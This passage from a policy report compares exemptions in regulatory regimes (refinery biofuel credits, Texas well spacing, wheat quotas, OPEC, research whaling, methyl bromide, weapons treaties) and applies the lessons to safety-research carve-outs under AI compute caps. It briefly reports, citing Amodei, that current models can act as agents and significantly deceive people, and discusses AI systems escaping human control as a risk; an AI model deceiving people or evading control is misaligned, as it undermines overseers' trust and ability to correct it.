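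EPA based the 70 percent on an estimate of how many credits the market could safely lose. Refiners had about 3.6 billion spare credits, and the largest previous one-year fall in that reserve, 0.94 billion, had caused no visible shortage. EPA concluded that the market could lose about a billion credits a year for two years, and 2 billion is roughly 70 percent of 2.89 billion. OPIS's *EPA Releases Full Guidance on Record High RVO for 2026, 2027* gives the resulting additions as 0.99 billion credits in 2026 and 1.04 billion in 2027. The 2026 addition accounts for roughly 0.6 of a percentage point in that year's standard.

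The forecast for 2025 proved far too low. On 31 August 2026, EPA (2026) exempted 29 of the 34 refineries that applied, 18 in full and 11 by half. They had owed 1.76 billion credits, compared with a forecast of 990 million. EPA's method averages the previous three years, so it lags when applications rise. The agency said more refineries had applied and their finances had changed.

EPA had said it would not revisit the matter once it knew the true figure, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). It later reversed that position and promised to make other refiners cover the whole gap of 770 million credits. Its October proposal would either split the extra obligation between 2026 and 2027 or put all of it on 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026). Comments closed on 4 December, the same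 day that EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan* (2026) reported that fuel retailers were pressing EPA to adopt the proposal. If EPA does, other refiners will have made up about five sixths of the credits exempted for 2025.

Ethanol credits rose 16 percent on the news of 31 August, which included the promise to pass the obligation on. Exemptions on that scale should have made credits cheaper, as they did in 2018. One jump in a volatile market is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if traders cared more about whether the exemptions were open than about how many there were.

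Making other refiners cover the exempted volumes also gave them a reason to fight the exemptions. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, called exemptions far above the forecast "a significant step backward". It had already complained that reallocation rewards exempted refineries at the expense of the majority, according to Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power*. American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' association, argued that EPA has no authority to raise the requirement merely because spare credits exist (AFPM 2025). It has challenged the final rule in court (AFPM, *Petition for Review*, 2026), and a ruling is unlikely before the end of 2027.

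Their complaint has some merit. The refiners paying in 2026 are covering exemptions for fuel sold as far back as 2023, a cost they could not have allowed for when they set their prices. For years they also had little chance to contest a rival's claim, because EPA treated applicants' names and its decisions on their petitions as confidential. It began publishing some details of petitions only in July 2022.

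Nothing has yet stopped the growth of these exemptions for good. The blanket denials of 2022 stopped it for three years, until the courts and a new administration reversed them. The size limit has been more durable, since Congress wrote it into the law and no EPA administrator can waive it. The Energy Department is now reviewing its 2011 scoring method.

### A well on every lot in East Texas

In 1919, the Texas Railroad Commission, a body of three elected officials that originally regulated trains, adopted Rule 37, which limited oil drilling by setting minimum distances between wells and from each well to the property line. The commission could grant exceptions to prevent waste or to protect an owner's property.

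The second ground was very broad because of how Texas treated ownership of oil. Under the rule of capture, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, even if it had flowed from under a neighbor's land, so an owner who couldn't drill would lose oil to neighbors who could. Texas courts held that every owner was entitled to a fair chance to recover the oil beneath their own land.

In the East Texas oil field, discovered in 1930, wells had to be 660 feet apart and 330 feet from the property line. A plot needed at least ten acres to meet these limits, and much of the field lay under small farms and town lots, so almost every small owner had a good claim to an exception. By the end of the 1930s the field had about 26,000 wells, roughly two-thirds of them drilled under exceptions. In the town of Kilgore, 24 wells stood on little more than an acre.

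Exceptions also led to more exceptions. A new well near a boundary drained the neighboring land, which gave the neighbor grounds for a well too. When an owner applied for additional wells, the commission compared the density of wells on the plot with the density around it, so each exception strengthened the neighbors' applications. In the mid-1930s, courts ended one abuse by refusing to let owners split up their land and claim a well for each piece.

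Rule 37 nearly collapsed as a limit on wells, much as the collapse argument predicts. Nothing capped the number of wells that could be drilled under exceptions, and the officials who granted them had to win elections in a state where small producers and landowners greatly outnumbered the big oil companies.

The commission also set a daily oil total for each field and divided it among the wells. An exception therefore allowed an extra well but little extra oil, because the new well's share came mostly from the existing wells' shares. Smuggling was widespread in the early years, but after that the limit on oil held up much better than the limit on wells.

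Because total output was fixed, the exceptions greatly reduced what large owners could produce. Suppose a field may produce 1,000 barrels a day and every well gets an equal share. One company has nine wells on 90 acres, and ten people each have one well on one acre. Each of the 19 wells gets about 53 barrels, so the small owners get more than half of the oil with a tenth of the land. Texas also guaranteed a minimum output to weak wells, which left even less for the other wells.

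Large companies went to court, with little success at first. In 1940 the US Supreme Court refused to second-guess the commission's formula for East Texas. In 1946 a Texas appeals court reasoned that a right to drill was worthless unless the well could earn a profit, so small plots had to be allowed enough output to pay for their wells. Industry and landowners spent a great deal of money on wells that the field didn't need.

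The change came in a dispute over the Normanna gas field. The commission had divided a third of the field's output equally among its wells and the rest by acreage. In 1961 the Texas Supreme Court struck down this formula because it let the owner of a 0.3-acre lot take many times the gas that lay beneath the lot. The court applied the same reasoning to another gas field in 1962 and to an oil field in 1964. In 1965 the legislature gave small owners an alternative with the Mineral Interest Pooling Act, which in many cases let them join a neighbor's drilling unit without the neighbor's consent and collect a share of its production.

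Owners of small plots could still get exceptions to Rule 37 after that, but in newer fields a well on a town lot no longer earned enough to pay for itself, so far fewer owners had a reason to apply. The courts and the legislature had stopped the growth in exceptions by removing the profit from such wells, after three decades in which hardly anyone had managed to tighten the test for granting them. East Texas benefited little because its wells had already been drilled.

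### Fifteen acres of wheat

American wheat quotas had an exemption that required no application. A 1938 law let the government limit how much wheat each farm grew if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Each farm received an acreage allotment and owed a penalty on wheat from any acres above it. From 1941, farms that planted 15 acres of wheat or less were exempt. Congress wanted to spare small farmers the burden and did not require proof of hardship.

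In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court explained why small farms mattered. It upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who had planted 23 acres of wheat instead of his allotted 11.1 and meant to use much of the crop on his own farm. The Court said that his wheat alone made no difference to the national market, but that the combined wheat of everyone in his position did. Likewise, farms with 15 acres affected the market together even though no single one did.

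The exemption's weakness became clear when quotas applied every year from 1954. The government supported the price of wheat, and larger growers helped keep it high by planting less. A farmer with an allotment of 6 acres could plant 15 without penalty and sell at that price, as could one who had never grown wheat. Many small farms in the Midwest and the East expanded toward 15 acres or took up wheat for the first time, while growers on the Great Plains, whose farms were far too large to qualify, had to stay within their allotments. If 300,000 farms had each added 10 acres, they would have planted 3 million extra acres.

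No official could refuse anyone this exemption. The government also could not make room for it by reducing other farms' allotments, because it had already cut the national allotment to the legal minimum of 55 million acres.

Even so, the quota did not collapse. Total plantings were close to 55 million acres around 1960, partly because some farmers planted less than they were allowed. Rising yields weakened the quota more than extra acreage did, increasing from about 18 bushels an acre in 1954 to about 26 in 1960. With their land limited, farmers got more wheat out of each acre, just as better algorithms get more capability out of each FLOP.

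In 1961 Congress narrowed the exemption for the next year's crop to 13.5 acres or the most wheat a farm had planted in any of the previous three years, whichever was smaller. The limit based on past planting mattered more than the modest cut from 15 acres, because it shut out newcomers and stopped farms with 5 acres of wheat from expanding to the full exemption. The RFS similarly limits relief to refineries that were exempt before 2011. There was little time to see how well the new rule worked, because in May 1963 growers voted down the quota for the following year, and mandatory wheat quotas never returned.

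### OPEC's recovering members

OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, decides exemptions by negotiation among its members. In November 2016 they agreed to cut output by about 1.2 million barrels a day from January 2017. Libya and Nigeria were exempt because civil war in Libya and militant attacks on pipelines in Nigeria had already reduced their production. Iran, which was recovering from sanctions, could raise its output slightly, up to a fixed ceiling.

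Libya and Nigeria would have passed most tests of hardship, because their troubles were severe, specific to them and easy to verify. But their exemptions were flawed because they had no ceiling or end date, and the troubles that had reduced their output could end quite suddenly. Between October 2016 and July 2017 Libya's production rose from just over 500,000 barrels a day to about a million, and Nigeria's rose by more than 100,000. Together they added around 600,000 barrels a day, which offset roughly half of the cut.

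These exemptions were open, since no other member's limit fell as Libya's output rose. Saudi Arabia voluntarily cut more than it had promised. In May 2017 the members extended the cuts into 2018, but the price of oil still fell from around 55 dollars a barrel at the start of the year to about 45 in June. American shale producers, who were outside the agreement, were also pumping more.

The other members responded by negotiating ceilings for Nigeria and Libya. In July 2017 Nigeria agreed to join the limits once its output settled at 1.8 million barrels a day, and in November both countries promised not to exceed their 2017 output in 2018. Libya was by then producing close to as much as it could, so the promise barely constrained it. Nigeria accepted an ordinary quota from 2019. The production levels that OPEC and its partners agreed for 2026 still left out Libya, Iran and Venezuela.

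## Have exemptions for research and safety stayed small?

Refineries and landowners asked for relief because a limit hurt them. Three international regimes instead exempt activities based on their purpose. Governments banned commercial whaling but not whaling for research, phased out a pesticide but kept it for pest control in trade, and outlawed chemical and biological weapons but not work on protection against them. Some of these exemptions shrank to almost nothing, while others grew or never had a limit.

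### Japan's research permits

Under the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, member governments set catch limits through the International Whaling Commission. A three-quarters majority can change a limit, but the change does not bind a member that objects in time.

Article VIII exempts research from the catch limits. Any member government may permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever number it "thinks fit". Since 1979 a government has had to show its proposals to the commission's Scientific Committee first, but the committee can only comment. The article also requires permit holders to process the whales they kill as far as practicable, so research produces meat that they can sell.

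In 1982 the commission voted to cut all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 Antarctic season. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, Japan objected, then withdrew its objection under pressure from the United States. Japan's last commercial season in the Antarctic was 1986–87, and its whalers returned the next season with research permits.

Japan had made little use of Article VIII until then. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, it killed 840 whales under permit in the 31 years before the ban, or about 27 a year. The annual figures in the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* add up to about 17,600 whales from the 1987–88 season to 2019, or about 550 a year. Japan argued that the commission had justified the ban by a lack of data on whale stocks, so it made sense to start collecting data at once. A simpler explanation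 that also fits the timing is that whalers have little need for research permits while they can hunt commercially. The size of an exemption before a limit takes effect is therefore a poor guide to its size afterward.

Japan's catch under research permits grew from 241 whales in 1988 to 1,243 in 2005, about 45 percent of the 2,769 it had caught in 1986. Even for Japan, which used the exemption most, it weakened the ban considerably but did not cancel it.

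Every other member could have done the same, but Japan accounts for about 95 percent of the whales in the International Whaling Commission's permit figures since 1986. Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under permit from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Norway and South Korea issued a few permits. The Soviet Union, which had caught more minke whales in the Antarctic than Japan, stopped without turning to permits. Most members no longer had a whaling industry. Norway had kept its objection to the ban, and Iceland later rejoined the commission with a reservation against it, so both had another lawful way to hunt.

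### The judgment of 2014

In 2010 Australia sued Japan over JARPA II, Japan's second Antarctic research whaling program, which Australia called a guise for commercial whaling. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) compares the program's catch targets with its actual catches.

| Species | Target per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
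| Fin whale | 10 for two seasons, then 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback whale | none for two seasons, then 50 | none |

The judges did not define science. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and a rule that researchers kill whales only when no other method would work, but the judges thought these described good research rather than all research. They accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, and that nobody can examine a whale's stomach contents without killing it. They also disregarded officials' motives, because governments often pursue several goals at once.

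The judges asked whether the program's design and scale were reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had to explain why they were, and its own belief that the permits served research was not enough. Japan could sell the meat to pay for the research, but it could not raise more money by killing more whales than the research justified.

Much of the judgment concerns how Japan's scientists arrived at 850 minke whales. They wanted to track, among other things, the share of adult females that were pregnant. The table shows how many whales they calculated they would need each year to detect a decline from a starting share of 90 percent.

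| Yearly rate of decline | Whales a year in a 6-year study | Whales a year in a 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Detecting a decline half as steep takes more than four times as many whales, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Doubling the length of the study cuts the number killed each year to about an eighth, because the decline continues for twice as long and there are twice as many yearly samples. A study that can detect a decline of 1.5 percent kills nearly 4,000 whales in total if it lasts six years and about 1,040 if it lasts twelve. Researchers can therefore justify almost any catch by choosing how precise and how quick the study should be, and an AI company asking for extra compute for safety experiments would have similar freedom.

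Nobody in the case disputed the formula, but Japan explained few of the choices it made in applying it, and those choices produced a figure of about 850 for one research item after another. For fin and humpback whales, Japan chose a 12-year period instead of a six-year one and set a target of 50 whales of each species, although its own calculations called for at least 131 to track changes in the age at which they mature. The International Court of Justice said this lack of explanation supported Australia's claim that Japan had settled on the total first and worked backward.

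The small catches did not help Japan's case either. Protesters had harassed its ships, a fire had cut one season short, and its main vessel could not haul large whales on board. Japan said it could still get useful results by continuing for longer or accepting less precision, which made it harder to see why it had needed 850 whales a year. It had no studies of whether nonlethal methods could replace some of the killing. A Japanese paper from 2007 described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover the cost of the research. By the time of the judgment, the program had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on nine of those whales. The judges accepted that the main results might come later.

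The judges ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan had to revoke them and could issue no more for JARPA II. They did not forbid new research programs, but said they expected Japan to take their reasoning into account.

Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15. It then began a new program with a target of 333 minke whales a year, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research, which designed and carried out the research. A panel of the commission's experts found that the proposal had not shown a need to kill whales, but had no power to stop the program. Japan also excluded disputes over marine life from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In each of the next four seasons it caught between 333 and 335 whales, fewer than the JARPA II average but more than in either of the last two seasons before the judgment.

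In 2019 Japan left the commission, gave up Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters. It caught 307 whales in 2020, less than half as many as in its last full year of permits. By then many Japanese had stopped eating whale meat, and Antarctic voyages were expensive, so the permits had probably kept a fleet working that the market alone would not have supported.

The judgment led Japan to cut the maximum number of minke whales it allowed itself to catch by almost two-thirds, from 935 to 333. But the judgment came 26 years after the first permits, and only because another government was willing to sue and Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

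### One pesticide, two exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, timber, grain and fruit. It also damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with two main exemptions.

The first covers critical uses. A grower has to show that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that no substitute is technically and economically feasible. In the United States, growers apply to the government, which chooses the uses to nominate. A committee of international experts reviews each nomination, and the treaty's members then approve a number of tonnes for a particular use and year. EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says that each round takes up to three years. The committee only advises, but the last approval, the Ozone Secretariat's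 *Decision XXXVI/8*, says that all members should strive to respect the committee's results.

The second exemption covers quarantine and pre-shipment uses. Quarantine treatments keep a foreign pest from entering or spreading in a country. Pre-shipment treatments are those that official rules require in the three weeks before export, even if no quarantine pest is involved. The Protocol leaves both out of each country's total, so no one has to apply for the exemption and there is no limit on the amount used. Governments decide which of their uses qualify and report the tonnage each year.

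The members were generous with critical uses at first. In March 2004 they approved more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 and later added more, according to Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine. For 2006 they approved over 11,700 tonnes and another 3,000 provisionally. The United States received about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, more than a third of what it had used in 1991.

By 2025 only Canada had a critical-use exemption, for 2.85 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), the treaty's expert body, received the last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026. Quarantine and pre-shipment use was around 10,000 tonnes a year for much of the same period, and 39 countries reported about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. Critical-use exemptions, which are reviewed, thus fell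 by more than 99.9 percent, while quarantine and pre-shipment use, which is not reviewed, fell by roughly a fifth.

Besides review, the two differed in how easily users could replace methyl bromide. A strawberry grower who loses it can try another fumigant, steam, or growing plants without soil. A log exporter has less choice, because the importing country decides which treatments to accept and wants proof that a substitute kills practically every insect. Some quarantine rules require methyl bromide by name. Growing trade also meant more cargo to treat.

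Pre-shipment use is harder to justify. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel considers several alternatives, including heat, cold, irradiation and other fumigants, to be safer and at least as effective. It suggests that governments limit the exemption for pre-shipment uses and focus on quarantine, where some countries may need methyl bromide for a long time. The European Union had already ended both uses in 2010, and its members continued to trade in timber and food. A shortage of substitutes therefore explains only part of the 8,000 tonnes, and the rest continues largely because nobody outside the country concerned can refuse it.

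The lack of a ceiling also makes the classification of each use more important. Sri Lanka first reported methyl bromide consumption for 2024 that would have exceeded its limit of zero, then confirmed that the gas had gone to quarantine and pre-shipment uses, which removed the excess. There is no sign that the correction was false, but an outsider could not check it from the figures. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that many countries still confuse the two categories, and that surveys have found methyl bromide in sectors with no exemption at all. Researchers have also measured unexplained emissions from China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. The end of critical-use nominations therefore doesn't prove that every farm has stopped using methyl bromide.

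The Protocol also exempts laboratory and analytical uses indefinitely, with no annual review, because laboratories need small amounts of many banned chemicals. Japan used this exemption in 2025 for about 7 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent whose limit is otherwise zero. The exemption has stayed small because chemists need little of the solvent and their experiments don't leave them with a product to resell. The Protocol also excludes from its limits chemicals that factories turn into other products. In 2024, that use accounted for 93 percent of the nearly 596,000 tonnes of phased-out substances that the Ozone Secretariat recorded. Most of that never reaches the air, so leaks and false labels matter more than the total amount.

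### Protection against chemical and biological weapons

A country may need to test its gas masks, antidotes and vaccines against the real agent to know whether they work. Both weapons treaties therefore permit protective work but limit it in different ways.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, puts the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, on a list called Schedule 1. A country may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts that those purposes justify. It may not hold more than one tonne in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

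Further limits apply within the one-tonne limit. A country may make the chemicals at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. It may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site. With the government's approval, each laboratory doing research or medical work may also make up to 10 kilograms a year, and those that make less than 100 grams need not declare it. Countries report the declared facilities' production every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors visit the facilities, check the records and measure what is there.

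Inspectors still have to consider what the chemicals are for, but they don't have to settle that question to find a breach. A country with three tonnes of sarin is in violation however good its reasons. The one-tonne ceiling also allows too little to be of much use in a war. Russia alone declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when the treaty took effect.

A tonne is still a lot of poison. The cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people with a few litres of impure sarin. The one-tonne ceiling stops a country from building an arsenal under the pretext of defence, but it can't prevent an assassination or a theft from a laboratory. Inspectors can count only what they find or what a government declares, so a hidden store could exceed a tonne for years.

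The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets no numerical limit on the germs and toxins a country may keep for peaceful purposes. It bans types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore grow as much anthrax as it can justify for testing vaccines. The treaty created no inspectors to check that justification, and negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

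Since 1987 members have exchanged yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and defence programs, but many members don't submit them and nobody checks their contents. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation.

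The drafters had reason to avoid a number, since a laboratory can grow a large batch of bacteria from a single vial within days, and the amount in the freezer is therefore a poor guide to what a country could produce in a war. But without a number or inspectors, other governments can only argue about intentions. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small production plant from ordinary commercial equipment, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. American officials called all of this defensive. Some arms control experts replied that the treaty bans germ bombs outright, so a defensive purpose could not excuse building one. No outside body ever ruled on the dispute.

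Secret violations are a separate problem from broad exemptions. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a vast offensive program, partly behind a civilian drug-making organization. It did not need a generous research exemption, and even a one-gram ceiling would have made no difference without inspectors.

### Ceilings, outside decisions and substitutes

The strongest evidence comes from methyl bromide, where outside decisions and substitutes together nearly eliminated one exemption. Substitutes let growers stop using the gas, and the yearly review gave them a reason to, since a nomination was supposed to fail once a feasible substitute existed. Either alone might not have been enough. Pre-shipment users have substitutes but no review, and many still use the gas. In 2005 the members had a review but too few accepted substitutes, and they approved thousands of tonnes.

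Whaling fits this explanation. Researchers could study some of their questions with skin samples, satellite tags and sighting surveys, but these methods produced no meat to sell. The Scientific Committee could point out these alternatives but could not require them. When judges had the power to decide, Japan lowered its target substantially but continued killing whales.

A numerical ceiling helps only if someone other than the claimant sets it. Every Japanese permit contained a number, but Japan chose it. The one-tonne limit on chemical agents is much more valuable because no country can raise it for itself. It's less clear that the limit is the reason stocks are small, since only about two dozen countries have declared a facility for making these chemicals, and many defence laboratories can do much of their testing with safer chemicals that behave similarly. The ceiling mainly limits how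 far a country could abuse the exemption.

Whether an exemption stays small also depends on what the exempt work produces. Laboratory chemicals stayed at low volumes without a ceiling or yearly approval, whereas research whaling expanded when it became Japan's only lawful way to supply its whale meat market from the Antarctic. Claimants are unlikely to put much pressure on a ceiling or a committee if the exempt output is useful only for its stated purpose. If the output is also what the limit was meant to restrict, as with whale meat, they have a reason to ask for more than the research needs.

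## Can a compute cap exempt safety research?

Like research whaling, AI safety research can produce what the limit restricts. A developer that studies why its model ignores instructions may learn how to train a more capable one. Advocates of compute caps still want some room for safety research, because a cap that also stopped that work would delay dangerous AI without making it safer.

### Why researchers want the compute

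Amodei wrote in September that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or significantly deceive anyone. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. Under a cap on training, researchers could still examine existing models, but they couldn't train large new ones to find out which training methods cause the dangerous behavior.

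Safety work can also use a lot of compute after training. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project, gives the example of better monitoring of AI systems while they run.

Developers seem to spend little of their compute on safety research. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then on research into making superintelligent AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Without a rule that sets compute aside for safety, a company under a tight cap might cut this research first.

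### Why the exemption is hard to confine

The same experiment can advance both safety and capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used a version of it to build ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and a regulator would know less about each experiment than the company running it. Every frontier developer could therefore truthfully claim the exemption.

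A size limit on exempt experiments would not solve this, because a lot of capability research is small too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 advances that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each advance's original paper. All 36 concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

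The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow 250 times as much in a single run without approval. Nine of the 36 advances took a negligible number of operations. Many of these nine were faster ways of doing the same calculations, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, although some tests needed many chips for a short time.

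About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or under a cap of eight H100 chips. The draft treaty allows 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Barnett, who helped write the treaty, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so these advances took more compute than estimated. But researchers under a cap would probably find ways to test their ideas with less compute. Caps may also restrict future research more than they would have restricted past research, since among advances that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that growth continued, the typical advance of this kind would take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

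### Exemptions by vote

The draft treaty regulates training runs by size and considers purpose only for the largest ones. Its training rules are in Article IV, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired the treaty. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must send the treaty's agency the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give agency staff access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend this period.

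A developer needs a carve-out for any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's executive council can approve carve-outs by a two-thirds vote for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The council can also use carve-outs to make approval the default for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would start the council with only the United States and China as members. A two-thirds vote would then require both countries, so either could block an exemption it thought would help the other. That protection would weaken as the council grew. With six members and equal votes, the other four could approve an exemption even if the United States and China both objected.

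The vote also approves an activity rather than individual applicants, so once the council had exempted safety evaluations, every laboratory could describe its next large run as one, and the agency would have to judge each description. The article sets no maximum size for such a run and no end date for an exemption. The Montreal Protocol gave its members more control through yearly tonnages for methyl bromide.

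A laboratory exempted from the compute limit would still have to follow the treaty's separate rules on research, which are meant to keep better algorithms from weakening the limit. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty restricts several kinds of research, including work on better AI chips and on methods that would make frontier models more capable or efficient. A division of the agency classifies restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and let the division review it. Nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research.

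These rules depend on what the research does, so they would restrict a safety experiment that makes training more efficient, even if the researchers meant well. Laboratories would therefore gain no advantage from calling their work safety research. But the rules are hard to apply, because researchers often don't know what an experiment will yield until they have run it. The division can also redraw the line between controlled and banned research at the request of researchers or governments. This would let it respond to new discoveries, but would also give every laboratory a reason to lobby it.

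### A single exempt laboratory

Miotti paired an early version of his compute cap with an exemption for only one body, an international laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium. The collapse argument does not apply to such an exemption, because no company can claim it.

One objection is that an AI system that escapes human control is just as dangerous if an international consortium built it as if a company did. On this view there is no sensible level for the cap. Countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects if doing so is clearly safe, and if doing so might be catastrophic, the consortium shouldn't exceed it either. A ban without exceptions may also be easier to defend in public than one that trusts a favored group with the most dangerous work.

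Defenders of a single laboratory can reply that the danger also depends on how carefully people work. A laboratory without rivals can wait for the results of a safety test, and governments can concentrate their inspectors and security in one place. There would also be fewer dangerous runs. If each run carried an independent 10 percent risk of extinction, as in the earlier example, allowing one run instead of ten would lower the total risk from 65 percent to 10 percent.

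The reply fails if current methods cannot produce controllable systems, because care would not help. The exemption is therefore defensible only if the laboratory must show that each step is safe before taking it. A draft treaty that Miotti co-wrote came closer to this standard. It omitted the exempt laboratory and allowed an international agency to lift the cap once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

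### Publication instead of a test of purpose

The AI Futures Project would divide each company's compute by use. At least 70 percent would serve outside customers, and at least 25 percent would go to published safety research or to nonprofits that do such research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, including the training of new models. The figures are examples, meant mainly for when AI can fully automate software engineering.

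Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data. Otherwise a company could have a friendly customer use the 70 percent to produce training data and sell it back.

Auditors would check that the company had published its code and results from experiments in the safety share. They would not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety, because a company that used this compute for capability research would be sharing its discoveries with all its competitors.

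Suppose a capability experiment would earn a company $30 million if it kept the result secret, but only $4 million if its rivals had the result too. If a safety experiment using the same compute is worth $5 million to the company, having to publish makes the safety experiment the better choice. But if the safety experiment is worth only $2 million, the company still does better with capability research, because it has to publish whichever experiment it runs. A publication requirement therefore weakens the incentive to relabel capability research as safety research, but doesn't always remove it.

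Publication also spreads any capability gains from the research, including to developers in countries without a cap. The draft treaty instead prohibits publishing banned research. Its drafters want to keep dangerous methods from everyone, whereas the AI Futures Project relies on companies' reluctance to help their rivals.

Publishing everything might also lead companies to keep their best models and production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less useful. The plan therefore lets companies withhold some code with the auditors' advance approval, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was published. They would still have to tell capability research from safety research, but only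 in disputes over redactions.

A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argues for going much further and opening all AI research to everyone. Outsiders could then check whether a company was following the rules, and experts at rival companies would have a strong incentive to report violations. The same post acknowledges that this would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China. For similar reasons, the AI Futures Project's domestic plan limits publication to safety research.

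### How much capability leaks out of safety research

To project the effects of their plan, the drafters assume that 25 points of safety compute (that is, 25 percent of the company's total) advance capability as much as 5 points of capability compute would. The spillover is then 5 ÷ 25, or one fifth. A company's effective capability compute is

5 + (25 × 1/5) = 10 points,

twice its official share.

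The drafters chose one fifth as an illustration and did not measure it, so the table shows what happens if it is wrong. It keeps the official capability share at 5 points and gives the effective share for two sizes of safety share. The last column covers the worst case, in which companies use all their safety compute for capability research.

| Safety share | No spillover | Spillover of one fifth | All of it advances capability |
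|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 25 points | 5 | 10 | 30 |

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability. In the table, that worst case is no worse than the expected result with a share of 25 points. The government would adjust the publication rules until they produced safety research without too much capability progress, and only then raise the share.

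Publication could make the spillover larger than the drafters assume, because each company can use what the others publish. If three equal companies each produced capability insights worth 5 points, with no overlap, each could draw on 15 points' worth. Its effective capability compute would be 20 points instead of 10. Overlapping research and redactions would lower that figure.

Gan includes the same one-fifth spillover in a model of how a developer should divide its compute. The model describes what follows from certain assumptions about risk and does not estimate the actual danger. In its main scenario, a developer moving at full speed spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on serving customers, and faces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months.

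Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent by cutting the customers' share lowers that chance to 58 percent. If the developer takes the same amount from customers but does most of the safety work early, the chance falls to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against all the later dangers.

Gan then compares a regulator who fixes constant shares before learning how safety research works with one who already knows, across 13 possible versions of the technology. In the ten versions without spillover, risk is at most 0.3 percentage points higher under the uninformed regulator. With spillover, it is up to 5.9 points higher under the same limit on lost customer service as before.

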